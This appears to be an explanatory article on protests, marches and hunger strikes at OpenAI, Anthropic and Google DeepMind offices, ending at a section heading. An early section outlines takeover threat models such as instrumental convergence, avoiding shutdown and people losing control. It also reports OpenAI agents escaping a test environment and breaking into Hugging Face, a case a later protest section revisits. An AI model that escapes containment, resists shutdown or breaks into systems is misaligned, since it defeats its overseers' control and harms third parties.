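# Street protests and hunger strikes at AI company offices

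## The groups, the companies and the demands

Since 2023, campaigners have marched, picketed, gone on hunger strike and blocked doors at the offices of companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Their main targets are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory). Most of the protesters want these companies to stop developing more powerful models, or at least to pause. The marches are still small, with hundreds of people at the biggest. The AI protests target private companies, whereas opponents of nuclear weapons mostly confronted governments, at bases and state laboratories.

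On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading in the largest public offering on record, more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters on Howard Street in San Francisco. By half past two the police had handcuffed at least four of them for blocking the lobby doors, according to Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026). Officers then formed a wall across the entrance while the remaining demonstrators paced around the building with their signs. The crowd included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives", according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Pho noted that Anthropic had itself warned, in its paperwork for the share sale, that advanced AI without proper guardrails could "pose catastrophic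 or existential risks to humanity".

### What the protesters fear

The protesters mostly fear superintelligence, AI that does not exist yet and would exceed human ability in nearly every field. The companies are openly trying to build it. PauseAI, the oldest of the protest groups, says the researchers doing this work admit they do not know how to keep such systems under human control.

A very capable machine could be dangerous even if nobody builds it to do harm. Engineers do not write a modern AI model's goals line by line. They train it and then test how it behaves, so it may pursue something they never intended. Whatever its goal, the system would probably do better at it with more money and computing power, and would certainly do worse if someone switched it off. Researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the way very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such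 as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. If the system were also better than people at science, hacking and persuasion, people might be unable to stop it. In the worst case everyone would die, and in a milder one people would survive but no longer control anything that matters.

In 2026, the protesters' main worry became recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. This would leave less time to notice and correct mistakes. The protesters had some reason to worry. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and it urged an industrywide pause (Fortune, 2026). *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said, in its filing for the share sale, that its technology had passed a threshold that calls for precautions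 against self-improvement.

Experts disagree about how likely any of this is, and some worry more about people using AI to wage war or spread disease (Morgan, 2026). Anthropic says that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable. But protesters can usually cite the companies' own statements instead of outside experts. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind put the risk of extinction from AI on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier work. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (keeping an AI's goals in line with what people want) well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the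 AI race*, 2026).

The usual explanation for why the companies carry on is competition. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described an industry in which no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. Experts told Fortune (2026) that a company that did so could lose ground to less careful rivals. This explanation is hard for protesters to answer, because the company accepts much of their argument but says that somebody else has to act first.

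### The groups

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, in May 2023. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, had published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. The letter inspired the group's name, and the institute is now its largest single funder, according to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. A pause is a halt to developing more powerful models, either for a set time or until stated conditions are met. PauseAI wants governments to agree on an international pause, with an agency to decide when work can safely resume. It thinks governments could enforce the pause because only a handful of firms make the advanced chips. Its members must obey the law when they protest. PauseAI US, a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, has the same rule.

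That rule led to the founding of Stop AI. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had both taken part in PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience, which means breaking the law openly and nonviolently for a public cause, usually while accepting arrest. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Kirchner and Reichstadter started Stop AI in 2024, and its members have since blocked office entrances and chained doors shut. The group seeks a permanent, binding international ban on superintelligence and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Morgan defines as AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Both founders had left by the end of 2025 after internal disputes, but Reichstadter has kept protesting and was one of the four people in handcuffs at Anthropic in November 2026.

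A pause and a ban differ less in practice than in name. In October 2025 five Nobel laureates and many other public figures called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for building it. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, described the signatories as the broadest group yet to sign an open letter on AI safety. Because the prohibition has conditions for lifting it, it is a pause by the definition above, though possibly a very long one, whereas Stop AI's ban has no such conditions.

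Stop the AI Race organises lawful marches to demand that the head of every major AI laboratory publicly promise to pause frontier development if every other major laboratory credibly does the same. This answers the companies' excuse about competition, because a chief executive can make the promise without losing ground. The novelist Robin Sloan, who joined one of the marches, wrote that he came because the demand was one somebody could actually meet, and that a protest against AI in general would not have drawn him. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI safety researcher, is one of the organisers. Futurism reported that nearly 200 people turned out for the group in March 2026, some of them from PauseAI and from QuitGPT, a boycott group that urges people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

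Roger Hallam, a founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, announced the launch of Pull the Plug in Britain in February 2026. The group focuses on harm that AI is already causing, and asks that ordinary people get a say in how AI enters their lives. That month it marched with PauseAI through King's Cross in London, in roughly equal numbers. The joint march was notable because campaigners focused on AI's present harms and those focused on the risk of human extinction have often seen each other as a distraction.

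Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched Irreplaceable, the largest and newest of the coalitions, in August 2026. On 20 October it held rallies in 50 American cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). About two dozen people came to the one at OpenAI's office in San Francisco. The coalition demanded a freeze on AI development while the public and Congress work out rules. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including Stop the AI Race, National Nurses United, Food & Water Watch and the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate organisation best known for sit-ins and its campaign for a Green New Deal. The organisers present the walkout as a successor to the rally of 12 June 1982, when a million people filled Central Park in New York to call for a nuclear freeze.

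The newer groups have brought a wider range of complaints. At OpenAI in October, one sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers" and another "We Didn't Elect Big Tech". Irreplaceable campaigns on jobs, children's safety and electricity bills. Its first two aims are a say for the public and a stake in the economy, and its third is to slow down dangerous systems. According to *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026), protesters gathered at the Nasdaq in New York on the day Anthropic went public and objected to the company's surveillance and military work, and to the risk to pension funds if its shares fell. Stop AI has also broadened its message. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of its organisers, told Morgan that the group now talks about autonomous weapons, surveillance and job loss as well as extinction, because "we don't want the message to be all doom".

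More grievances should bring more people, but they also change what counts as success. A rule about where data centres may draw water could satisfy someone protesting over water use, but not someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. PauseAI's British branch tries to manage this by treating job loss and autonomous weapons as serious problems that also lead people towards the argument about extinction, and by keeping its one policy demand, a pause, in its name.

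### Why these offices

A few private firms do nearly all the work that the protesters want stopped, and their San Francisco offices are within walking distance of each other. On 11 July 2026, hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters in Mission Bay to Anthropic and then to Google DeepMind's local office. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) shows the march along this route. In London, DeepMind has its headquarters at King's Cross, and OpenAI has an office in the same part of the city. Irreplaceable describes "a few rooms in Northern California" where executives are trying to settle everyone's future.

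The women who camped at Greenham Common in England in the 1980s could protest outside an air base that housed government-controlled American cruise missiles, but frontier AI has no equivalent government facility. Most of the machines are in data centres that may be hundreds of miles from the people who use them. The companies' offices house the staff, including the executives who could order a halt and the researchers who would have to carry it out. Some of those researchers already agree with the protesters. When Reichstadter chose to fast at Anthropic in 2025, supporters granted that it was the more careful company. They defended his choice partly by saying that its employees cared about safety, so a hunger strike at the entrance might start an argument among them.

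Protesters also find company offices a convenient place to make demands of others. Participants in the October walkout gathered outside OpenAI, but they directed their demand at Congress.

### The demands

The narrowest demand is that a company keep a promise. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other firms promised to let independent bodies test their models before release and to be open about the testing. In June 2025 PauseAI argued that Google had released a model without doing so, Foot reports in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*. DeepMind replied that it continued to develop its testing and reporting.

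Elliot Callender, who began fasting outside Anthropic in November 2026, set conditions that cover most of the range of protesters' demands. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) listed eight, any one of which would end the fast. They run from a warning on Anthropic's products to a ratified treaty against further AI development. Another, a collapse of civil infrastructure lasting more than 72 hours, is presumably a circumstance in which he would stop fasting rather than a demand.

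The table lists protesters' demands roughly from smallest to largest. The later ones are directed more at governments than at companies.

| Demand | Who made it | Of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Let outsiders test models before release, and report on it openly | PauseAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind |
| Put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on every product | Elliot Callender, 2026 | Anthropic, with OpenAI next |
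| Promise to pause if all the other major laboratories do | Michaël Trazzi, 2025; Stop the AI Race, 2026 | Google DeepMind's chief executive in 2025; the head of every major laboratory in 2026 |
| Give up recursive self-improvement | Demonstrators on 19 November 2026 | Anthropic and other AI companies |
| Stop developing frontier AI now, whatever rivals do | Guido Reichstadter, 2025 | Anthropic |
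| Freeze AI development until there are rules | Irreplaceable, 2026 | Congress |
| Pause more powerful models everywhere until they are safe | PauseAI | Governments, by international agreement |
| Ban AGI and superintelligence permanently | Stop AI | Governments, by international agreement |
| Shut down OpenAI and every other company building AGI | Stop AI | The US government |

### Chronology

- 2023: Two people demonstrate at King's Cross, London. The *Islington Tribune* is the only newspaper to report it.
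- May 2023: Joep Meindertsma founds PauseAI, which holds its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.
- 2024: Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter start Stop AI.
- February 2025: Stop AI members protest at OpenAI's headquarters and later face criminal charges.
- 30 June 2025: PauseAI calls a protest near Google DeepMind over the Seoul promises.
- 1 September 2025: Reichstadter begins a 30-day fast outside Anthropic. Within the month The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) counts three men fasting against AI.
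- October 2025: Five Nobel laureates and others call for a prohibition on superintelligence.
- November 2025: An investigator for Stop AI's legal defence serves a subpoena on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on stage in San Francisco.
- November 2025: OpenAI tells staff to shelter in place after callers warn police of a threat from Kirchner.
- December 2025: San Francisco jails Reichstadter for allegedly breaking a court order to stay away from OpenAI.
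- February 2026: About 300 people march through King's Cross with PauseAI and Pull the Plug.
- March 2026: Stop the AI Race marches on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.
- 10 April 2026: An attacker tries to firebomb Altman's home. PauseAI and Stop AI condemn the violence.
- June 2026: Anthropic urges an industrywide pause.
- 11 July 2026: Hundreds march between the three companies' offices in San Francisco.
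- August 2026: Irreplaceable launches.
- 20 October 2026: Irreplaceable's walkout reaches 50 American cities and campuses.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic goes public. Police arrest protesters at its San Francisco doors and at the Nasdaq in New York.
- 23 November 2026: Callender posts the first daily update from a fast outside Anthropic.
- 2 December 2026: Callender, aged 22, reaches the tenth day without food, according to Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*.

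## Lawful marches and pickets

A lawful protest at a company's office does the company almost no direct harm. A picket stays in one place but leaves the entrance open, so employees can still get to work, and a march moves on after a few speeches. Any pressure on the company comes through other people, such as customers, politicians, or employees who start to wonder whether the protesters are right.

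The organisers need press coverage. They hope it will embarrass the company and attract recruits, who will make the next protest bigger and harder for the press to ignore. This can fail because too few reporters cover the protest. When Alistair Stewart and Joseph Miller protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, one local newspaper covered it, so hardly anyone who hadn't walked past could have known about it. Even when the press does turn up, the company may issue a bland statement and carry on as before.

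Recruits don't necessarily come from protests. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days in September 2026. They had been reading about AI agents that hacked companies and about the warnings of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic. "Suddenly the message clicks," said Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK. Three years of small protests didn't cause that surge, though they may have helped, because PauseAI already had a name and a sign-up form when people went looking for a group to join.

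### The mock trial at Google DeepMind

PauseAI's protest at Google DeepMind on 30 June 2025 is a good case for judging what a lawful protest adds, because the complaint was specific and most of the surrounding events have known dates.

The complaint went back to the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Campaigners sometimes described these as stricter than they were. PauseAI told supporters on its sign-up page for the protest that Google had pledged to test its models with independent evaluators before release. But the passages quoted in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) call for input from outside evaluators only "as appropriate", and for companies to disclose how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in testing. Under that wording, a company could arguably skip outside testing and still keep its promise, as long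 as it told the public.

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a safety report. Fortune (2025) pointed out that this seemed to break a 2023 promise that Google and other companies made to the White House to publish a report with every major release that advanced the state of the art. The release would be hard to call minor, since Google was advertising how far the model had beaten its rivals.

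Google said in its defence that the release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who runs the Gemini product, said that the company had already done safety tests and would publish them when the model went into full production. But days before Doshi said this, according to TIME, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Most people would say that a product with that many potential users has been released.

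Google then released the missing documents in stages. It published a model card (a document on how a developer built and tested a model) 22 days after the release. The card was only eight pages long by TIME's count, or six according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. On 28 April Google added 17 pages on specific tests, which had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The company mentioned outside testers but did not name them. In May it said a fuller technical report would accompany the final version of the model, and a longer report appeared in late June.

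By the evening of the protest, Google had published much of the overdue information, but it still hadn't disclosed which outside parties had tested the model, or when. PauseAI's three demands addressed this gap fairly well. It wanted Google to accept that a model is deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for future safety reports, and to name the government agencies and other outside parties that test each model, with the dates of testing.

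A hundred people signed up online. "Just a few dozen" came, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, but PauseAI still called the protest its biggest so far. The group had held its first conference in London that month, with around 60 volunteers, which helped raise turnout. One protester, Louis Bergman, had flown in from Philadelphia.

Protesters staged a mock trial outside DeepMind's office in Handyside Street. This was a sensible choice, because a trial gives photographers something to photograph, and passers-by can understand the charge "you broke your promise" without knowing anything about superintelligence.

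The charge got little attention in the coverage, though. Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* opened with the possibility of everybody dying. Bergman told the paper that AI would "kill you and your kids", and Ella Hughes, who organised the protest, talked about German law graduates who couldn't find work. The Seoul promises took up a few lines. It's hard to blame the reporter for printing what the protesters said. But anyone at Google who read the story would have found the one complaint the company could easily fix among much larger ones it couldn't.

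After the protest, Loubser printed a statement from Google saying it would "continue to evolve our model testing and reporting". Foot had printed the same statement, word for word, a week earlier, before the protesters held their mock trial of DeepMind.

### The letter from parliamentarians

Two months later, PauseAI volunteers emailed their members of parliament and asked them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. PauseAI UK released the letter on 29 August with 60 signatures, including that of Des Browne, a former defence secretary. The letter repeated the three demands from June word for word.

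News reports called the signatories British lawmakers or parliamentarians, which is true but makes the group sound more important than it was. The list has since grown to 63 names, of whom 14 are MPs (out of 650 in the House of Commons), 22 are peers or bishops, and 27 sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Still, they came from more than ten parties, and a company headquartered in London has reasons to care what they think.

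Google had earlier left a journalist's question about government testing unanswered. It now told TIME that it was keeping its Seoul commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through checks by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers. Google admitted that the institute had received the model only after the public release, which confirmed much of what the campaigners had suspected. The statement did not define deployment or give a timetable.

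The protest itself added very little to this that anyone can see directly. Fortune and others were already complaining in early April, and the first two batches of documents came out that month. Google had said in May that the late-June report was coming, so its appearance close to the protest is weak evidence that the protest influenced it. The admission about the institute came after a letter with 60 names on it and a reporter's questions.

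The protest may have mattered more for its effect on PauseAI. The group settled on three demands that it could reuse, and it gathered volunteers willing to write to an MP. People who have given up an evening to stand outside an office are probably easier to persuade to send an email, and writing letters is a natural next step for a group that has just seen a company dismiss its protest. Still, PauseAI might have managed both without standing in Handyside Street.

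Later in 2025, Google gave the institute access to Gemini 3 Pro before releasing it. PauseAI UK's organisers think their letter was at least part of the reason. The timing fits, but it would also fit if Google had learned from five months of bad press or had planned the change anyway.

Some people who work on AI safety also argue that PauseAI focused on the wrong moment in a model's life. If the worst dangers arise when a company uses a powerful model internally, before the public sees it, then a report on release day comes too late to help. PauseAI grants that today's models can't cause mass destruction, but replies that if companies get away with breaking small promises now, there is little hope of holding them to bigger ones later.

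Other companies had similar or worse records on safety reporting. Elon Musk's xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July, and OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, the same time Google took to publish its first model card. Miller told TIME that PauseAI had focused on Google because it was nearby. That's understandable, since volunteers protest where they can get to after work, but it means a company's chance of being picketed depends partly on where its offices are.

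### The London march of February 2026

On Saturday 28 February 2026, a much larger crowd returned to the same streets, marching from OpenAI's London office through the King's Cross area, past Meta, DeepMind and Google. Afterwards, the marchers held an assembly and discussed their fears about AI in small groups. MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal covered the march, whereas coverage in 2023 had come from one local paper.

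PauseAI (2026) put the number of marchers at more than 300 and described a single demand, that the companies' chief executives publicly support a pause in the development of advanced AI. Hassabis had already said he would support one in principle, so the marchers asked the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to do the same. The demand was modest and quite shrewd, because they could meet it without stopping work that day and a rival had already expressed support.

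PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, which wants citizens' assemblies with legally binding powers to decide how companies develop AI. Speakers and marchers raised many different concerns. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and said little about AI. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come because AI companies were "scraping our work". One musician told Transformer that AI should need a licence, to restrict its use to legitimate purposes. Others brought up water and data centres. Evans (2026) reports in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* that the chants ranged from "It's not too late to regulate" to a rhyme about how everyone would die.

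The organisers thought this variety was their best argument. "We do not agree on everything," Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told the crowd outside DeepMind, before arguing that people with such different worries had all concluded that AI should slow down. The argument has some force, because a company can dismiss a few dozen people who fear extinction as eccentrics, but would find that harder if illustrators and trade unionists stood with them.

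The marchers may not all have wanted AI to slow down. A licensing scheme for musicians' software or a payment to illustrators would not slow the race to build superintelligence, so a company could settle with some of the marchers and give the others nothing. Transformer's reporter also found that the people he asked hadn't been following that week's biggest AI story, the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. This was a good sign for recruitment, because the call to march had reached beyond the usual circles, but it also meant that many of the marchers weren't there to press a company on any particular decision.

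Evans, who attended the march for The Spectator and clearly disliked it, reported that it held up a number 73 bus, then three lanes of traffic, and for a few minutes an ambulance with its siren on. Meta put six guards across its entrance, and guards at DeepMind told people to step back. A lawful march does cause some disruption, but mostly to people driving through King's Cross rather than to the companies.

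The two groups later marched separately in London. On 21 November 2026, PauseAI drew about 1,000 people to call for a moratorium on the most advanced systems. Two weeks later, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds through central London behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, its invitation to the December march, Pull the Plug listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage as concerns, and asked for regulation and democratic oversight but didn't mention a pause.

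### San Francisco in the spring and summer of 2026

Three days after the London march, about three dozen protesters picketed OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco over its new contract with the US Department of Defense. They held signs that read "Sam Altman is watching you" and chanted through a megaphone as employees got ready to go home, according to Local News Matters (2026). Protester Rachel Zubrin called the contract "absolutely unforgivable". Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes people who were probably employees going in and out, "studiously avoiding eye contact". OpenAI didn't comment.

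Altman had already given some ground. The day after announcing the contract, he took questions from the public on X and conceded that the deal was "rushed" and that its "optics don't look good", as Futurism's *Against the Machine* reported. As at DeepMind, the company had started responding to general outrage, some of it from customers who were leaving, before any protesters arrived. The picket did let people who were already angry find one another. A 26-year-old tech worker who attended a protest over the contract in a cardboard robot mask told The San Francisco Standard that it was a first, and that "we're not normally political people."

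Stop the AI Race made a more precise demand on 21 March, when it led a march from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI to ask each chief executive to pledge to pause AI development if rivals do. Nearly 200 people came, according to *Nearly 200 Protesters Demand AI Development Pause in San Francisco* (2026), which relied on reporting by the local station ABC7 News. On 11 July, hundreds marched between OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind.

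Later that month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the AI company employees' petition to the US government. This was not quite what the marchers had wanted. Fortune reported that the petition asked the government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, so signing it did not commit Amodei to halting anything. There is also no good reason to credit the marches for this, since so many of the signatories had worries of their own and worked much closer to the problem than any of the marchers.

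### August to October 2026

On 14 August, demonstrators walked into the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, wearing hot pink vests marked "AI agent". They carried balloons and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI", a joke about the company's escaped agents. *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue* (Bishop, 2026) describes the protest as one stop on a national campaign against the expansion of AI, and reports that it drew national attention, some of it mocking.

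A stunt like this relies on a striking image rather than a large crowd. Few people cared how many protesters were in the lobby, and a clip of a dozen people in pink vests can spread further online than one of 200 people with ordinary placards. The stunt hasn't necessarily failed if people share the clip to mock it, as long as they also learn that OpenAI's software had broken into another company. The risk is that viewers will remember the balloons but not the break-in.

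It was also close to the limit of lawful protest, because a lobby is private property and the company can tell visitors to leave. Four days earlier, more than 30 students had gathered at OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington. Police arrested 13 people there after the group occupied the front lobby for two hours, according to Common Dreams.

Other protesters went to conferences, where they could find the industry's customers as well as its staff. A coalition demonstrated at OpenAI's developer conference over immigration and military contracts. On 17 September, about two dozen people stood outside Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). In late October, climate activists from a group called Troublemakers objected to new data centres at Seattle AI Week. They interrupted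 the opening panel, on how Washington State could stay competitive in AI, several times (Bishop, 2026, *AI optimism meets data center backlash as protesters disrupt Seattle AI Week*).

For the walkouts of 20 October, Irreplaceable spread its supporters across 50 cities and campuses instead of gathering them in one place. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's San Francisco office, where Jeremy Ornstein of Irreplaceable and Max Blair of Stop the AI Race spoke, KQED reported. That was a very small crowd for a national day of action outside the world's best-known AI company. If turnout was similar at the other sites, about 1,200 people took part across the country.

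Spreading protests across cities does have an advantage, because it can draw local news coverage in each one. Two days before the event, Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) told local viewers what the students wanted. A march in San Francisco would probably not have made the news in Boston. Since the demand was for Congress to act, local coverage in many districts may have been more useful than a crowd outside one company's office.

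### Counting the crowds

Estimates of the crowd at the February march in London vary widely. Evans saw about 100 people at the opening rally. Transformer estimated 300 at the peak, and PauseAI reported more than 300. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the assembly afterwards. These figures could all be right, because they measure different things. But in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer described marching "with thousands of other people". That is inconsistent with the other figures, and it's safer to rely on the reporter and the organisers, who roughly agree.

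The table gives one figure for each event, from a reporter where possible.

| Date | Where the protest went | Turnout | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Google DeepMind, London | 2 | Joseph Miller, who was one of them |
| Monday 30 June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | A few dozen | Transformer |
| Saturday 28 February 2026 | OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, London | About 300 at the peak | Transformer |
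| Tuesday 3 March 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | About three dozen | Platformer |
| Saturday 21 March 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, San Francisco | Nearly 200 | ABC7 News |
| Saturday 11 July 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, San Francisco | Hundreds | Hunter |
| Thursday 17 September 2026 | Dreamforce, San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez |
| Tuesday 20 October 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | About two dozen | KQED |
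| Thursday 19 November 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | More than 100 | Pho |
| Saturday 21 November 2026 | Downing Street, London | About 1,000 | Mills |
| Saturday 5 December 2026 | Downing Street, London | Hundreds | Mills |

PauseAI UK's organisers say that attendance at their protests has doubled roughly every seven months. In London it has, if anything, grown faster. At that rate, the 300 people who came in February would have become about 700 by late November, but about 1,000 came, even though Pull the Plug had supplied half of the February crowd. Attendance in San Francisco has fluctuated instead, rising in the summer, falling to two dozen in the autumn, and rising again on the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

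The day of the week explains part of this. Every protest in the table that clearly drew hundreds of people was on a Saturday, while most weekday protests drew a few dozen. Organisers therefore have to choose between a large crowd and access to employees, because most of the people they might embarrass or persuade are at home on Saturdays. A Tuesday evening protest can meet OpenAI's employees as they leave work, but with only about three dozen protesters.

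London's biggest crowd marched to the prime minister's residence rather than to a company's office. The November marchers walked from near the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, where they called for a pause and for international regulation, according to Ciudad CCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. PauseAI had always wanted governments to impose the pause. DeepMind's office had been a manageable target for early protests of two people or a few dozen, but with 1,000 people PauseAI could take its demand directly to the government.

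## Hunger strikes

Hunger strikes appeal to a movement that usually draws a few dozen people on a weekday. Organisers of marches spend much of their effort getting others to turn up, but a hunger strike needs only one person, who refuses food until the target meets a demand or the striker gives up. A striker who sits outside an office all week also sees the employees arrive every morning, which avoids the problem of protesting on Saturdays, when most of them are away.

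At least six people went on hunger strike to protest AI between September 2025 and early December 2026, five of them outside the offices of Anthropic or Google DeepMind. None had got what they asked for by then.

### How a hunger strike puts pressure on its target

Someone who only half believes that AI will kill everyone can still hold a sign saying so, but few people would endure the discomfort and danger of going hungry for weeks for a belief they held lightly. Economists call this a costly signal, an act that is evidence of sincerity because an insincere person wouldn't do it. People who had taken the talk of extinction for a pose might at least wonder why a protester has stopped eating.

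But the signal only shows how strongly the striker believes something. Mikhail Samin, who shares the strikers' fear of extinction, made this point in September 2025 when he criticised the first AI hunger strikes. He argued that the public needs to learn that scientists think AI might kill everyone, and why, rather than that somebody is terrified of AI, and that a hunger strike conveys neither the scientists' view nor their reasons. He also thought an extreme act on behalf of an unfamiliar idea was more likely to push the idea to the fringe than into the mainstream. Others replied that people have to start talking about the danger before anyone can explain the arguments to them. Who is right probably depends on how much of the argument reporters include in their stories.

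A hunger strike also has a time limit, because the striker gets weaker every day and will eventually eat, collapse or die. With other protests, a company can usually wait for people to lose interest and go home.

If the striker collapses, people may blame the target for not preventing it by agreeing to the demand, but only if they already think the demand is fair and the target could have met it. People would not blame a bank, for example, for refusing to give its deposits to a hunger striker. The striker also needs publicity, because a fast can't embarrass the target if nobody hears about it.

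Hunger strikes suit prisons well because the government has to keep the people it locks up alive. In July 1909 Marion Wallace Dunlop, a suffragette in London's Holloway prison, stopped eating because the authorities wouldn't treat her as a political prisoner. They released her after 91 hours. When other suffragettes copied her, prison doctors began to feed them by force. The government then no longer had to release strikers before they starved, but the force-feeding caused an outcry.

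Anthropic has no control over a man holding a hunger strike on a public pavement. It didn't put him there, has no obvious legal duty to keep him alive, and can't make him eat. It can also keep working while he sits there, so any sense of responsibility has to come from its employees' consciences or from what the public thinks of them.

### What fasting does to the body

In the first day or two, the body uses up the sugar stored in the liver. It then lives mainly on fat, which the liver turns into ketones, a fuel the brain can use. Many people find that hunger fades at this stage. Reichstadter was at this stage on day nine of his hunger strike at Anthropic and said he was "holding up okay", according to Wilkins's *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*.

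The body also breaks down muscle, including heart muscle. Within two or three weeks, strikers often feel cold and weak, and may faint when they stand up. A shortage of thiamine (vitamin B1) can cause permanent brain damage, which is one reason strikers take vitamins. They also take electrolytes, such as sodium and potassium salts, because the heart needs them to keep a steady rhythm. Around the sixth week, some strikers start vomiting, become confused and have trouble controlling their eyes. The ten republican prisoners who starved to death in Northern Ireland in 1981 lived for 46 to 73 days without food. Starting to eat again is dangerous too, because a sudden meal can upset the balance of salts in the blood badly enough to stop the heart.

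The length of a hunger strike affects how much pressure it puts on the company. A healthy adult who drinks water and takes supplements will probably survive a fast of two or three weeks, though not safely, and the company can easily look this up. If a striker announces a three-week fast, the company knows that it can do nothing and the striker will most likely survive. A striker who intends to fast for 40 days or more poses a far more serious threat, but may die before learning whether it worked.

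### Does the target have to be a government?

In 2008, the sociologists Stephen Scanlan, Laurie Cooper Stoll and Kimberly Lumm published a study of hunger strikes around the world between 1906 and 2004. Governments were the usual target, which is a fairly weak reason to doubt that the tactic suits companies. Prisoners hold many of the world's hunger strikes because they have few other ways to protest, and usually a government has imprisoned them. How often people fast against a target also doesn't show whether fasting works against it.

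Much older fasts had private targets. In early medieval Ireland, someone with a claim against a person of high rank, such as an unpaid debt, could fast outside that person's house. The fast probably lasted from sunset to sunrise, so starvation was unlikely. Under the law, a defendant who ate during the fast without offering to settle could owe double, and one who ignored the fast altogether lost the right to enforce his own claims against others. A claimant who kept fasting after a fair offer lost the claim.

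A hunger strike can work against a private wrongdoer, at least where everyone agrees on what it means to refuse the striker. An Irish lord who ignored a man fasting at his door would be at a disadvantage in his next dispute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, faces no such rule. The Irish custom also dealt with definite debts, so a neighbour could judge whether an offer was fair. It would be harder to say what would be a fair offer to someone who wants a company to stop its main line of work.

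A closer comparison is the 1918 strike at privately owned textile mills in Ahmedabad, in western India. The owners had offered a 20% rise, and the workers wanted 35%. When the workers began to lose heart, Gandhi, their adviser, vowed not to eat unless they stayed on strike until there was a settlement. The owners agreed to arbitration after three days, and the arbitrator eventually awarded the full 35%. But the owners could afford the rise and wanted their mills running again, and some of them were Gandhi's friends. Gandhi later admitted that this friendship had made the fast an unfair form of pressure. The AI hunger strikers had no friends in charge of the companies and no striking workforce behind them.

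### Guido Reichstadter at Anthropic

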